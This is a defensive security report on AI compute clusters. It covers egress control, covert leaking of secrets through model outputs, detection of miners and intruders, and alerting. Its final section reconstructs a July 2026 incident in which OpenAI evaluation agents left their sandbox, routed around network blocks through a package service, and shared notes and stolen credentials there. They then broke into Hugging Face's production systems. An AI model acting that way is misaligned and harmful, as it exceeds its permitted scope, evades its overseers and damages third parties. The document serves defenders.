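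A thief who knows the seed can change words only where candidate words were nearly tied. On one model, such a thief sent 0.03 bits per token and went undetected through all 250 answers in the test. If the thief could sustain that rate and received all of the cluster's million tokens a second, stealing a terabyte would take more than eight years, or about three months with 32-fold compression. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, which the cluster produces in less than a hundredth of a second. Limits on volume therefore protect large files well but do little to protect small secrets.

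The same is true of research ideas, which can leak in a conversation, as RAND warns.

### Disks and people

A terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive. Someone who can plug one into the right machine bypasses the network, which is why Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their estimates. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) lists conventional protections for data centres, including bans on bringing storage devices in or out, destruction of old data, and rules that two people must be present. Encrypting the weights on disk helps protect them if someone removes a drive, unless that person can also get the key.

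Strict network limits make this problem larger because legitimate transfers need another route. At 10 megabits per second, a company would need over nine days to send a one-terabyte model to its second data centre, so staff will ask for an exception or carry the model on a disk. Either can be safe if two people approve it and somebody tracks the disk, but an intruder will look for these exceptions.

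### RAND's security levels

The five security levels that Nevo and colleagues at RAND set for model weights depend on more than egress control, so the last column here only roughly matches the controls discussed above to those levels.

| Level | Attackers | Egress controls that make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary firewall |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Default-deny with an allowlist |
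| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Bucket restrictions, no transitive routes, a limit on total volume |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies | A much lower limit and checks on the model's answers |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations | No outside network, limits built into hardware, control of physical media |

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to defend against criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3. The protections don't cover states that target the company specifically. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report that no leading AI developer could yet stop such states.

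*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets detailed requirements for the highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, published the first draft in March. The requirements are meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The whole research network must have no outside connections. Within it, the machines that hold weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and this limit is meant to work even if every other control has failed and nobody has noticed. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks.

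The draft leaves the speeds open, to be set for each model and threat. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. For a busy public service, this is true of only a few days' worth of output, as the arithmetic above shows. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory whose models do research internally, where the assumption is easier to meet. Even there, training one model across several sites might become infeasible. As a speculative example, they suggest carrying the updates between sites on disks once a day.

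In July 2026, RAND extended its security framework from model weights to research ideas, listing 44 ways of attacking them and defining a separate set of five security levels. A company could do well on one scale and badly on the other, because limits on outbound data volume do little to protect ideas.

### The cost to researchers

Egress control slows researchers most when they are exploring. Suppose each of 100 researchers needs one new package or dataset a week and waits four hours for approval. Together they wait 400 hours a week, the equivalent of ten full-time jobs, though they can usually do something else while they wait. If an automatic check clears 90% of requests within minutes, the total falls to about 40 hours. The check might accept any package version that has been public for a week and has no known malware, and send all other requests to a person.

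A limit on outgoing traffic still allows large downloads, because a download sends back only short acknowledgements, perhaps 1 or 2% of its volume. Under a limit of 10 megabits per second, a researcher could still fetch data at several hundred megabits per second. A separate machine with internet access and no company data can download datasets and place them in a bucket for checking.

The cost falls further if the operator keeps internet access and valuable files apart instead of applying one policy everywhere:

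| Workload | Holds weights or private data | Outside destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Yes | None |
| Model server | Yes | None, as answers leave through the gateway |
| Notebook with customer data | Yes | None, but it can use the package mirror |
| Notebook with public data | No | Listed sites, through a proxy |
| Sandbox for model-written code | No | None, with packages chosen in advance |

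The researcher with the public notebook can work almost as before, because an intruder there would find little to steal. A sandbox gets no internet access even though it holds nothing valuable, because its code might attack other people's systems. The strictest rules mostly apply to the jobs that need the internet least. They are hardest on a researcher who wants to try a new tool on private weights, because she has to wait for approval of the tool or test it first on a public model.

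Before enforcing a new policy, the operator can log each workload's connections for two weeks. This yields most of the allowlist and avoids many failures on the first day, but it misses rare connections, such as those a job makes only when it recovers from a crash. On AWS, operators tend to forget that container images come partly from a bucket that Amazon owns. An endpoint policy that doesn't allow access to that bucket can stop new pods from starting.

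Some exceptions will always be necessary. Each should specify one workload, one destination and an end date. Network policies, like role assignments, can't expire by themselves, so a scheduled program has to delete those past their end date. Otherwise, a rule added for a two-day download may still be in force a year later.

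## Detection: unexpected jobs, accelerator use, permission probes and traffic

An intruder who uses a stolen account within its permissions, its quota and its allowed destinations breaks none of the rules described so far. The operator can catch such an intruder only by noticing unusual activity on the cluster.

A detection signal needs three parts: the behavior being measured, its normal range, and the most common innocent causes of readings outside that range. "High GPU use" is useless as a signal on a training cluster because GPU use should be high there. "An account that has never used more than two nodes has just submitted a job to 40" is better because it includes a normal range. The likely innocent cause is a researcher's first large run. Writing that cause down saves time when the alert fires, because the responder knows what to check first.

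### Jobs

| Signal | Normal range | Likely innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An account's first job | A few new accounts a week | A new colleague |
| An image the cluster has never run | Several a day for research, almost none for serving | A rebuilt image with a new version number |
| A job outside the account's usual hours | Varies by person | A deadline, travel or a scheduled job |
| A privileged container or host mount | System namespaces only | A driver update |
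| One job pinned to each node | The maintenance account only | A hardware health check |

Unexpected jobs, unexpected accelerator use and permission probes are weak signals on a research cluster, where people constantly try new things. They are much stronger on a serving cluster, which may run the same four container images for a month. Each kind of workload therefore needs its own baseline. Amazon's GuardDuty service builds one automatically from a cluster's audit log and flags images that the cluster or account rarely uses, according to AWS (2023).

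An alert for jobs pinned to every node would have caught the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers, who spread that way. Researchers rarely pin jobs like this because they leave placement to the scheduler. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers' scripts also killed rival miners and other processes that used more than 25% of a processor, so a run of legitimate jobs that fail for no clear reason is also worth investigating.

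Kubernetes' audit log records new pods but not the jobs that start inside an existing Ray cluster, so the operator also has to collect Ray's job history. If users share a Ray token, only the log of the proxy in front of Ray shows who submitted a job.

### What accelerators report

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads counters from each GPU. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, describe the main ones:

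| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Utilisation | Share of time that at least one program function was running on the GPU |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time that the GPU's computing units had work, averaged over all units |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were busy |
| Memory used | Gigabytes of GPU memory that programs occupy |
| Interconnect traffic | Bytes per second to other GPUs (over NVLink) and to the host (over PCIe) |
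| Energy | Total consumption since the driver started |

Utilisation is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread. A single small function running continuously produces 100% utilisation even if most of the chip is idle.

Normal GPU utilisation is also low. Cankur and colleagues analysed 75,703 jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer in March 2025. About 85% used a single node, for 55 minutes on average. Mean utilisation was highest, at 47 to 48%, for jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs. An alarm for half-idle GPUs would therefore go off often during normal use. Job length may be more useful, since Perlmutter limits jobs to 48 hours and a miner earns more the longer it runs. However, the researchers excluded jobs with a mean utilisation below 1%, so their baseline omits the range in which a hidden miner may appear.

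### Telling mining from training

During training, GPUs repeatedly process a batch of data and exchange gradients, pausing at times to load data or save a checkpoint. Inference load rises and falls with customers' requests. A cryptocurrency miner repeats one calculation indefinitely, and each GPU can work alone, so the load is steady, with little traffic between GPUs and usually little use of the matrix units. A miner also has no reason to save checkpoints or report progress to the experiment tracker.

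Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, looked for the execution patterns of the core mining algorithms in a processor's performance counters, so that one detector would work for many currencies. Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, used GPU load and memory use. In his tests, the miners' GPU load typically varied by less than 3.1 percentage points, against at least 4.7 for most legitimate programs, and the miners filled at least 96% of GPU memory. His program caught eight of ten miner configurations and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs. The two miners it missed varied their load between 60 and 90%.

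Tanana's legitimate programs were mostly games, graphics software and benchmarks on one desktop GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. A large training job may also run steadily and fill the memory, so his rule could flag it. He says it is unclear whether his method can find a miner running alongside AI training. He summarises two studies from 2023 with better results. One detected more than 98% of mining from the magnetic field around the GPU, with under 0.7% false alarms, but every machine would need an external sensor. The other added GPU readings to processor counters and detected 99.86%.

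The broadest recent test, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), aimed instead to help regulators find undeclared training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine basic readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training samples as training. Disguises missing from its training data could lower its accuracy considerably, although it recognised them once it had been trained on examples.

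An operator could also use the classifier to look for jobs that claim to be training but don't resemble it. The 1.1% of training samples that the classifier missed would then be false alarms. Each sample covers 30 seconds, so a day-long training run has 2,880 samples, and about 32 would be flagged. The operator would therefore have to judge a job by hours of samples instead of one. The evidence on mining is also thin. Only 36 of the runs were mining, all on single machines with at most eight GPUs, and none were disguised as training. The only disguised runs were training jobs that imitated other work.

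Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, report an apparently clear signature of mining, but they tested a "proxy miner" rather than a real one. The proxy ran the same matrix multiplication as their training test, with different scheduling. On an NVIDIA L40S GPU, it drew 87 watts, about twice the idle level, and kept the clocks high while reported utilisation stayed at 0%. They say no legitimate workload shows this pattern.

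High power without visible activity is common. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. In jobs of at least two hours, GPUs with a program loaded spent 19.7% of the time in this state, often because the program was waiting for data. One L40S drew about 110 watts while its job did almost nothing, versus 35 watts with no program loaded. An alarm based on Benda and colleagues' signature would probably flag a large share of legitimate jobs.

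No study here tested real miners among real training jobs on a large cluster. Accelerator readings can help a responder decide which suspicious job to look at first, but they are too weak on their own to justify stopping a job.

### How miners hide

Cryptominers mostly hide by using less of the hardware than they could, by looking like other workloads, or by avoiding whichever monitoring tool the operator watches. Countering any of these takes little effort if the operator has a second source of information.

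The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers limited their processor use to 60%, which left legitimate jobs enough capacity to keep running, although Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw compromised clusters at 99%. The attackers gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. They sent mining traffic over an encrypted connection on port 443, so it looked like web browsing. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilisation while programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, because the miner ran as a separate process that Ray did not count.

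The operator can use that mismatch as a signal by comparing the orchestrator's allocations with what the hardware reports, then investigating any GPU whose memory is in use without a corresponding job. A rule based only on full memory, like Tanana's, would probably have missed this case. If the GPU was an A100, the model the attackers preferred, 23.9 gigabytes was at most 60% of its memory.

Miners that use ordinary processors need separate attention. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that a throttled miner can use no more processor time than a web server or database. Its detector instead monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. In tests on 123 real samples of mining malware, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of attacks caught, was 96% for whole machines and 92% for individual processes.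 Monitoring used 0.06% of a machine's processor time. The samples came from a 2022 collection, so newer miners may be harder to catch.

A miner that limits itself to 10% of a GPU to avoid detection earns roughly a tenth as much as it would using the whole GPU, and the owner loses less too. But the intruder still has access and may be collecting keys.

### Permission probes, tokens and secrets

Kubernetes can record every request to its API server, including the identity that sent it, the action and the object. On Amazon's EKS, this audit log is off by default, according to trackr.live, and the operator pays by log volume. EKS has a separate authenticator log, which shows cloud identities logging in to the cluster but not what they do there. An operator who keeps only the authenticator log to save money loses all the signals below.

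| Activity | Event in the audit log | Likely innocent cause | More suspicious if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission probe | `create` on `selfsubjectrulesreviews` | A deployment tool or management console | The identity belongs to a node or a job |
| Token request | `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | A kubelet renewing a pod's token | No pod on that node uses the account |
| Secret read | `get`, `list` or `watch` on `secrets` | A controller loading its settings | One identity reads many secrets within a minute |
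| Refused request | Any action with the response code 403 | A role that lacks a permission it needs | The same identity tries many kinds of object |

The first event is a permission probe, a request to the API server to list what the caller may do in a namespace. An intruder with a stolen token has good reason to send one, unlike an ordinary training job. Some legitimate tools also send them regularly, so trackr.live recommends measuring the normal level on each cluster for a couple of weeks and then excluding those tools. The order of events matters more than any single event. A permission probe followed by a token request and a privileged pod warrants immediate investigation.

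Refused requests help reveal intruders, because intruders have to guess. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune (2026). But some failures leave no audit event, and an intruder who starts with an administrator's account may rarely be refused.

Token requests are the hardest of the four signals to use. A kubelet renews a one-hour token after 48 minutes, or 30 times a day, so a cluster with 500 pods produces 15,000 normal requests daily. If each one raised an alert, responders would soon turn the rule off and miss an intruder's request.

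A better rule compares each request with a list of which pods run on which node:

| Request from node 17 | Pods on node 17 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token for `finetune-job`, one hour | One uses `finetune-job` | Ignore |
| Token for `backup`, one hour | None uses `backup` | Alert |
| Token for `storage-driver`, one hour | One uses `storage-driver` | Ignore |
| Token for `storage-driver`, 24 hours | One uses `storage-driver` | Alert if its pods normally request one hour |

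The third row is a gap because an intruder with the node's identity could have sent the same request. Checking the requested lifetime and audience helps only if the intruder asks for something unusual. The list of pods must also stay current, and trackr.live warns that the program that updates it can stop and go unnoticed for a month.

Audit logs also record secret reads incompletely. The event for a `list` request doesn't include the names of the secrets returned, so a rule that matches on one secret's name won't detect it. Reading a secret on the node where a pod has loaded it produces no audit event.

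The use of a node's cloud credentials from outside the node is a stronger signal, because only the node should be using them. AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* rates their use outside Amazon's cloud as high severity. The most likely innocent cause is an unusual network route, such as traffic relayed through the company's own data centre. If the activity continues from the same place, GuardDuty eventually treats it as normal and stops reporting it, according to trackr.live. Responders should therefore keep the case open until they have explained the first alert, even if no more arrive.

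### Traffic

A default-deny egress policy makes detection easier because any blocked attempt is unusual. If a pretraining job tries to reach an unlisted address, either it has a new dependency or someone has compromised it. Where a workload may reach many destinations, the operator can flag the first connection to each new one. The most common harmless causes of these alerts are a new dataset and a content delivery network that has changed its addresses, so it is better to compare domain names than addresses where the logs contain them.

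Mining leaves recognizable patterns in network traffic even when the content is encrypted. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, list persistent connections to mining pools, regular exchanges and abnormal session lengths. Monitoring agents also hold connections open and send small messages at regular intervals, so the operator has to exclude these agents by name.

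Traffic volume needs a separate baseline for each destination. A job that normally saves a 140-gigabyte checkpoint to its usual bucket every hour should still trigger an alert if it sends five gigabytes to a new address. A single limit for the whole job would either miss data theft of that size or flag every checkpoint.

Scans inside the cluster are fairly easy to recognise. A job on eight machines connects to seven peers, the storage service and perhaps the package mirror. A pod that tries port 8265 on 500 addresses in a minute is scanning for Ray dashboards. The operator's own inventory scan looks the same, so it should run from a known address at known times. An intruder who tries one address an hour can cover the same 500 in three weeks, so the operator should also count the distinct addresses each pod contacts over a week. RDMA traffic won't appear in logs that the operating system collects.

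Sandboxes for AI agents need a different approach, because an agent legitimately starts many programs and tries many things that fail. Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends alerting on outcomes instead, such as a process that collects credentials or contacts an unusual site. It also recommends keeping those alerts on even for approved agents.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a cluster runs 50,000 jobs a day, of which one a month is malicious. A signal detects 90% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones, which would be excellent by the standards of the studies above. In a 30-day month there are 1.5 million jobs. The signal produces 0.9 real alerts on average and 1,500,000 × 0.001 = 1,500 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

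0.9 / (0.9 + 1,500) = 0.06%.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team spends 250 hours a month to find less than one malicious job. After dismissing a thousand false alerts in a row, people are also likely to dismiss the real one.

Requiring two signals of the same quality to agree before alerting greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, if the signals are independent. Both flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of malicious jobs and one in a million legitimate jobs. The month then has an average of 0.81 real alerts and 1.5 false ones, so 35% of alerts are real. However, the chance of missing the attack rises from 10% to 19%.

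In practice, the two signals often have the same innocent cause. A new colleague who starts her first large job on a Saturday, with a new image and a new dataset, sets off four of the signals above at once. If the second signal goes off for only 10% of the first one's false alarms, the gain mostly disappears:

| Rule | Real alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
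| One signal | 0.9 | 1,500 | 0.06% |
| Two independent signals | 0.81 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Two signals, 10% overlap in false alarms | 0.81 | 150 | 0.5% |

Several signals can also miss the same attack. A cryptocurrency miner that runs slowly keeps GPU utilisation, power and temperature down together, so alerts on all three are not much better than an alert on one. Different kinds of signal tend to fail together less often. For example, an unusual GPU reading and a refused request to the API server have few innocent causes in common, although a badly configured new job could produce both.

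Chakravorty and Elsayed show that a model can have high accuracy even when most of its alerts are false. Because no public dataset of mining in the cloud exists, they used two general network-attack datasets. On one of them, five of six models were about 96% accurate, yet 57% of the events they flagged were false alarms. Only 2.8% of the test events were attacks, so a program that labelled everything as normal would have been 97% accurate. The sixth model's alerts were 99% correct, but it missed 28% of attacks.

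Accuracy also depended on how the researchers set up the test. One model scored almost 100% when its input included the time of each event, because the attacks had happened in blocks and could be identified by their timing. On the second collection, the models scored above 99.5% on a random sample but only 77 to 80% on a test that included new kinds of attack. An operator who reads about a detector with 99% accuracy should ask for its false alarm rate and its results on new kinds of attack.

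### Attacks on the monitoring

Attackers may also be able to reach the cluster's monitoring software. NVIDIA's metrics exporter, DCGM Exporter, usually publishes its readings on port 9400. Markovic (2026) reports in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 of these exporters open to the internet between March and May 2026. None required a password, and together they listed over 12,000 GPUs worth an estimated $100 million. A stranger can use the readings to see which machines have the most valuable GPUs and how busy they are.

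About a quarter of the machines also exposed debugging pages that let visitors hold a request open for as long as they chose. Enough simultaneous requests could use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava's researchers first blamed the operators, then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official container. The flaw, CVE-2026-47483, has a severity of 8.2 out of 10. NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 28, 2026, and Lava's account reached the press in October. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known attacks on the day of the bulletin.

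Crashing the exporter doesn't give an attacker control of a GPU, but a miner that starts afterwards won't show up in the readings. Operators should replace the affected versions, up to 4.8.2 according to NixOS's *NIXPKGS 2026 2306*, and let only the monitoring system connect to port 9400. They should also set an alert for when a machine running jobs stops sending readings. The usual innocent causes are reboots and upgrades, which they can check against the maintenance schedule. A similar exporter from AMD had a worse flaw in one of its packages, which could let a stranger change a GPU's configuration.

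An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can falsify its readings. Readings from power meters in the rack are harder to falsify because the machine doesn't control the meters. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's GPU readings with those from a meter at the wall socket and found that the two agreed fairly well. The meter also detected the extra processor work that some disguised jobs caused, which the GPU readings missed. Each machine should send its logs, as soon as it writes them, to a separate account where the cluster's administrators can't delete them.

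### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key or token that no legitimate program uses. The operator leaves it where an intruder would look, gives it no useful permissions and raises an alert whenever someone tries it. Because normal use is zero, these alerts largely avoid the base-rate problem.

An operator can put a cloud key called `BACKUP_KEY` in the environment of every notebook, with a different key for each team. Each key belongs to an account with no permissions. If an intruder copies the environment and tests the keys, the cloud refuses the request and records the attempt in its audit log. The responder can tell from the key which team's notebooks to check.

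The alert should go off only when someone uses a decoy key, because backup programs and secret scanners read everything and would trigger an alert on reads every day. Some scanners also test whether the keys they find still work, so the operator has to tell the scanners' owners about the decoys or recognise the scanners' addresses. A curious researcher may also try a decoy key.

Decoys work on networks as well. A fake Ray dashboard that no job needs can reveal an internal scan at the first connection. But a decoy catches only intruders who touch it. A miner that never looks for keys, or a thief who already has a valid account and knows what to take, may never touch one. Decoys cost very little, so the operator should use them alongside the other signals.

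### How long to keep the logs

A mining operation called WatchDog ran undetected for two years, according to Park and colleagues, and ShadowRay 2.0 may have been active for 14 months before Oligo found it. An operator who discovers an intruder after that long, but has only 90 days of logs, can't find out how the intruder got in or which keys they took at the start.

GPU readings are cheap to store. Lei and colleagues took readings every second and needed 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 servers would produce at most 1,000 × 100 megabytes × 365 = 36.5 terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing a full year of readings would cost $730 a month, less than renting one GPU continuously at $2 an hour.

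Audit logs can cost much more, and trackr.live found no general figure from AWS for their volume. A reasonable compromise is to keep routine token renewals for a few weeks, but keep refused requests, secret reads, role changes and new pods for at least a year. The operator also needs the job history for the same period, because a GPU reading means little without the job that produced it. Lei and colleagues let users opt out of data collection, which is considerate in a research project, but a security monitor can't allow this because intruders would use it to avoid detection.

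### Who gets the alert and who may stop a job

An alert helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In July 2026, Hugging Face's systems connected the signs of the intrusion but did not page anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Paging people for every signal would be just as bad, so the response should depend on how often each signal is wrong:

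| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a decoy credential | Page the responder on duty |
| A node's credentials appear outside the cloud | Page the responder on duty |
| Permission probe, token request and privileged pod in sequence | Page the responder on duty |
| Two weaker signals from different families | Review the same working day |
| One weak signal | Store it for later comparison |

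The operator should test the whole route from alert to response, for instance by using a decoy key on a Saturday night and timing how long a person takes to respond.

The responder on duty needs authority to stop any job without first asking its owner. If an intruder has stolen the owner's account, a message to that account may reach the intruder, so the responder should phone the owner instead. Stopping a job by mistake usually costs little. If a run on 512 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping it loses half an hour of work on average. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 512 × 0.5 × $2 = $512, plus the time to restart the run.

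Stopping jobs automatically is riskier because nobody may be awake to restart them. If a program stops an eight-GPU job at midnight and the GPUs sit idle for eight hours, that costs 8 × 8 × $2 = $128. At that rate, the 1,500 false alarms in the example above would cost $192,000 a month. Only signals that are rarely wrong should stop a job automatically. Park and colleagues' system, CryptoGuard, looks for further evidence, such as a tampered task schedule, before it acts against a suspected miner.

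Before stopping a job, the responder should save a list of its processes and open connections if that takes only a moment. On a virtual machine, the responder may be able to pause the job and save its memory, which can contain the attacker's program and the keys it collected. Miners often add a scheduled task that restarts them, so ending the process is not enough. The responder also has to revoke the job's credentials and search the other nodes for the same program.

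An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic stop could use that trigger to shut down other people's jobs. A limit of, say, five automatic stops an hour prevents the attacker from halting the whole cluster this way, and the system should page someone when it reaches the limit.

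## How the controls performed in the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, so it had turned off safeguards used on its public models. The models worked as agents, which can run programs and use tools. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the test answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

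Both companies have described their own failures at unusual length. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The two accounts rest partly on separate evidence. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used and matched them with its own, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI worked from its own records and had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details that affect how much each control mattered.

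### Chronology and figures

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging notes through the package service and getting internet access they should not have |
| June 27 | A port-sweep alert leads OpenAI's responders to an evaluation, which they let continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package service, rebuilds it and resumes its cyber evaluations |
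| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and go on to take over nodes |
| July 12–13 | Agents reach more clusters, the company's private network and its source code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An alert about identities leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations |
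| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups from July 9 to July 13 in an interactive replay of its timeline. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same total, with 4,914 actions (28%) on July 9 and 10 and a peak of 7,677 on July 11. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents did not obtain anything from Hugging Face's production systems until after July 10. The total therefore measures the whole campaign and overstates what Hugging Face's own controls faced.

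Neither company has tested the cheapest fixes suggested below against the same agents. They are inferences from the published accounts.

### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the internet indirectly through Artifactory, the internal package service. On July 9, OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent that tried to connect directly, and the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

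OpenAI could have closed this route when it rebuilt the service on July 6. It blocked the functions it knew to be flawed and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send, but the service could still reach the internet. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were reading a public website through it, and they later exploited a previously unknown flaw.

The easiest effective change was probably a firewall rule, enforced outside Artifactory, that let it connect only to the package registries it needed. Because such a rule doesn't depend on Artifactory being free of flaws, it would have blocked access to most of the internet even after agents took Artifactory over. Some risk would have remained, because the public can publish to many registries. The agents did use someone else's account on an outside storage platform to hold stolen data and their own files.

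### One credential for many workloads

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service. Agents in separate tests could therefore write to the same place without exploiting a flaw, and from May they used it as a message board to share techniques and, later, stolen credentials. On July 10, one agent posted 14 access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. The next day, another posted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems.

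The sandboxes were otherwise isolated from each other, but this service undid much of that isolation. A separate credential for each workload would have helped OpenAI trace the notes. Giving the sandboxes read-only access would have been simpler and more effective, since a job that installs packages rarely needs to publish any.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads when it rebuilt the service. Two days later, agents were leaving notes again, this time in folder names, so they could evidently still write to the service. Read-only access would have forced each agent to work alone, but it might not have protected Hugging Face, because a single workload carried out much of the main attack chain.

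### Two alerts at OpenAI

On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The staff on call still advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but a likely reason is that a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce port scans, so the alert had an obvious innocent cause. The problem was where the scanning took place. A simple remedy would have been a written rule to stop an evaluation as soon as it touches a machine outside its assigned targets.

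That rule would have taken effect two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations on July 5 and resumed them two days later with the route to the internet still open. The rule would also have needed to require that someone remove the route before a restart, not just fix the flaw that agents had used last time.

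The June responders' findings also didn't reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the service, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Sending a one-page record of the June case to whoever approved the restart might have changed that decision.

The July 19 alert concerned unusual requests under the package service's cloud identities. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets management service and took control of a Kubernetes node. These agents, from a later run with a different model, had found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and the key still worked.

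Pausing the evaluation at the first alert, before anyone knew the cause, would have been the easiest way to protect those secrets. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the intrusion there had ended six days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies realized their incidents were connected on July 20, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found.

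### Strangers' files beside production credentials

Closed ports did not protect Hugging Face, because its own cluster fetched the attacking agents' file. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, the agents started with no network route to the cluster and controlled only the contents of a dataset. Hugging Face lets anyone upload datasets, and it processed them in production pods whose environment contained passwords and tokens. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of these was a permanent password for an internal database.

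The stolen user tokens were less important than they may seem. They let the agents upload files, but so would a new account.

Turning off two features of the dataset-loading software would have taken the least work, and Hugging Face has since closed both, but this approach requires knowing which features are dangerous. A more reliable change would have been to process untrusted files in pods without secrets or Kubernetes tokens, and to pass the results as plain data to a separate program that holds the database password. This takes some engineering, but an agent that ran code in such a pod would have found little there.

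Egress rules would have been hard to get right. The agents ran code on 41 workers and exchanged instructions and results with them through public datasets on Hugging Face's site. Even an allowlist that permitted only this site would have left that channel open.

### Node credentials and the storage driver

The pods could also get their node's cloud credentials from the metadata service. Blocking this takes a couple of settings on the node, so it is probably the easiest fix in the attack chain. In trackr.live's reconstruction, the agents used the node's identity to get tokens for a storage driver, then used the driver's rights to take over the node. Without the node's credentials, they could not have got beyond the worker by that path.

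OpenAI's report, however, suggests a second path to Hugging Face's clusters, in which an agent used a worker's own service account to read the secret of the tool that manages access to them. If that is right, blocking the metadata service would have protected the nodes, but protecting the clusters would also have required removing the worker account's permission to read that secret.

According to trackr.live, the driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and the agents used it to start privileged pods on eleven nodes, with the host's files mounted. The pods started replacements for themselves, so deleting them would not have been enough. OpenAI confirms that the agents had administrator rights on "at least one" production node. Hugging Face's figure is probably more accurate, since the company could inspect the machines.

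If the driver didn't need to create pods for its ordinary work, removing that one permission from its role would have closed this path. An admission rule against privileged pods could also have closed it, unless the rule exempted the namespace the agents used, as the `safe-pods` policy exempts `kube-system`.

### One secret object, 136 keys

A single Kubernetes Secret in Hugging Face's production cluster held 136 keys. Kubernetes grants access to a Secret as a whole, so a program that needed one key could read all of them. Splitting the Secret by service would have taken little work. But by then the agents had administrator rights on several nodes and could probably have collected many keys one pod at a time, so each key's permissions mattered more than where it was stored.

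Hugging Face's private network ran on software from Tailscale, and new machines could join it with a reusable key intended for machines that run automated tests. Tailscale says the agents used this key to register 181 nodes, or members of the network. Some of these may be the same machine joining again, since Hugging Face describes the agents' sandboxes as short-lived. Once on the network, the agents could reach source code that Hugging Face had closed to outside addresses, and they downloaded four private repositories.

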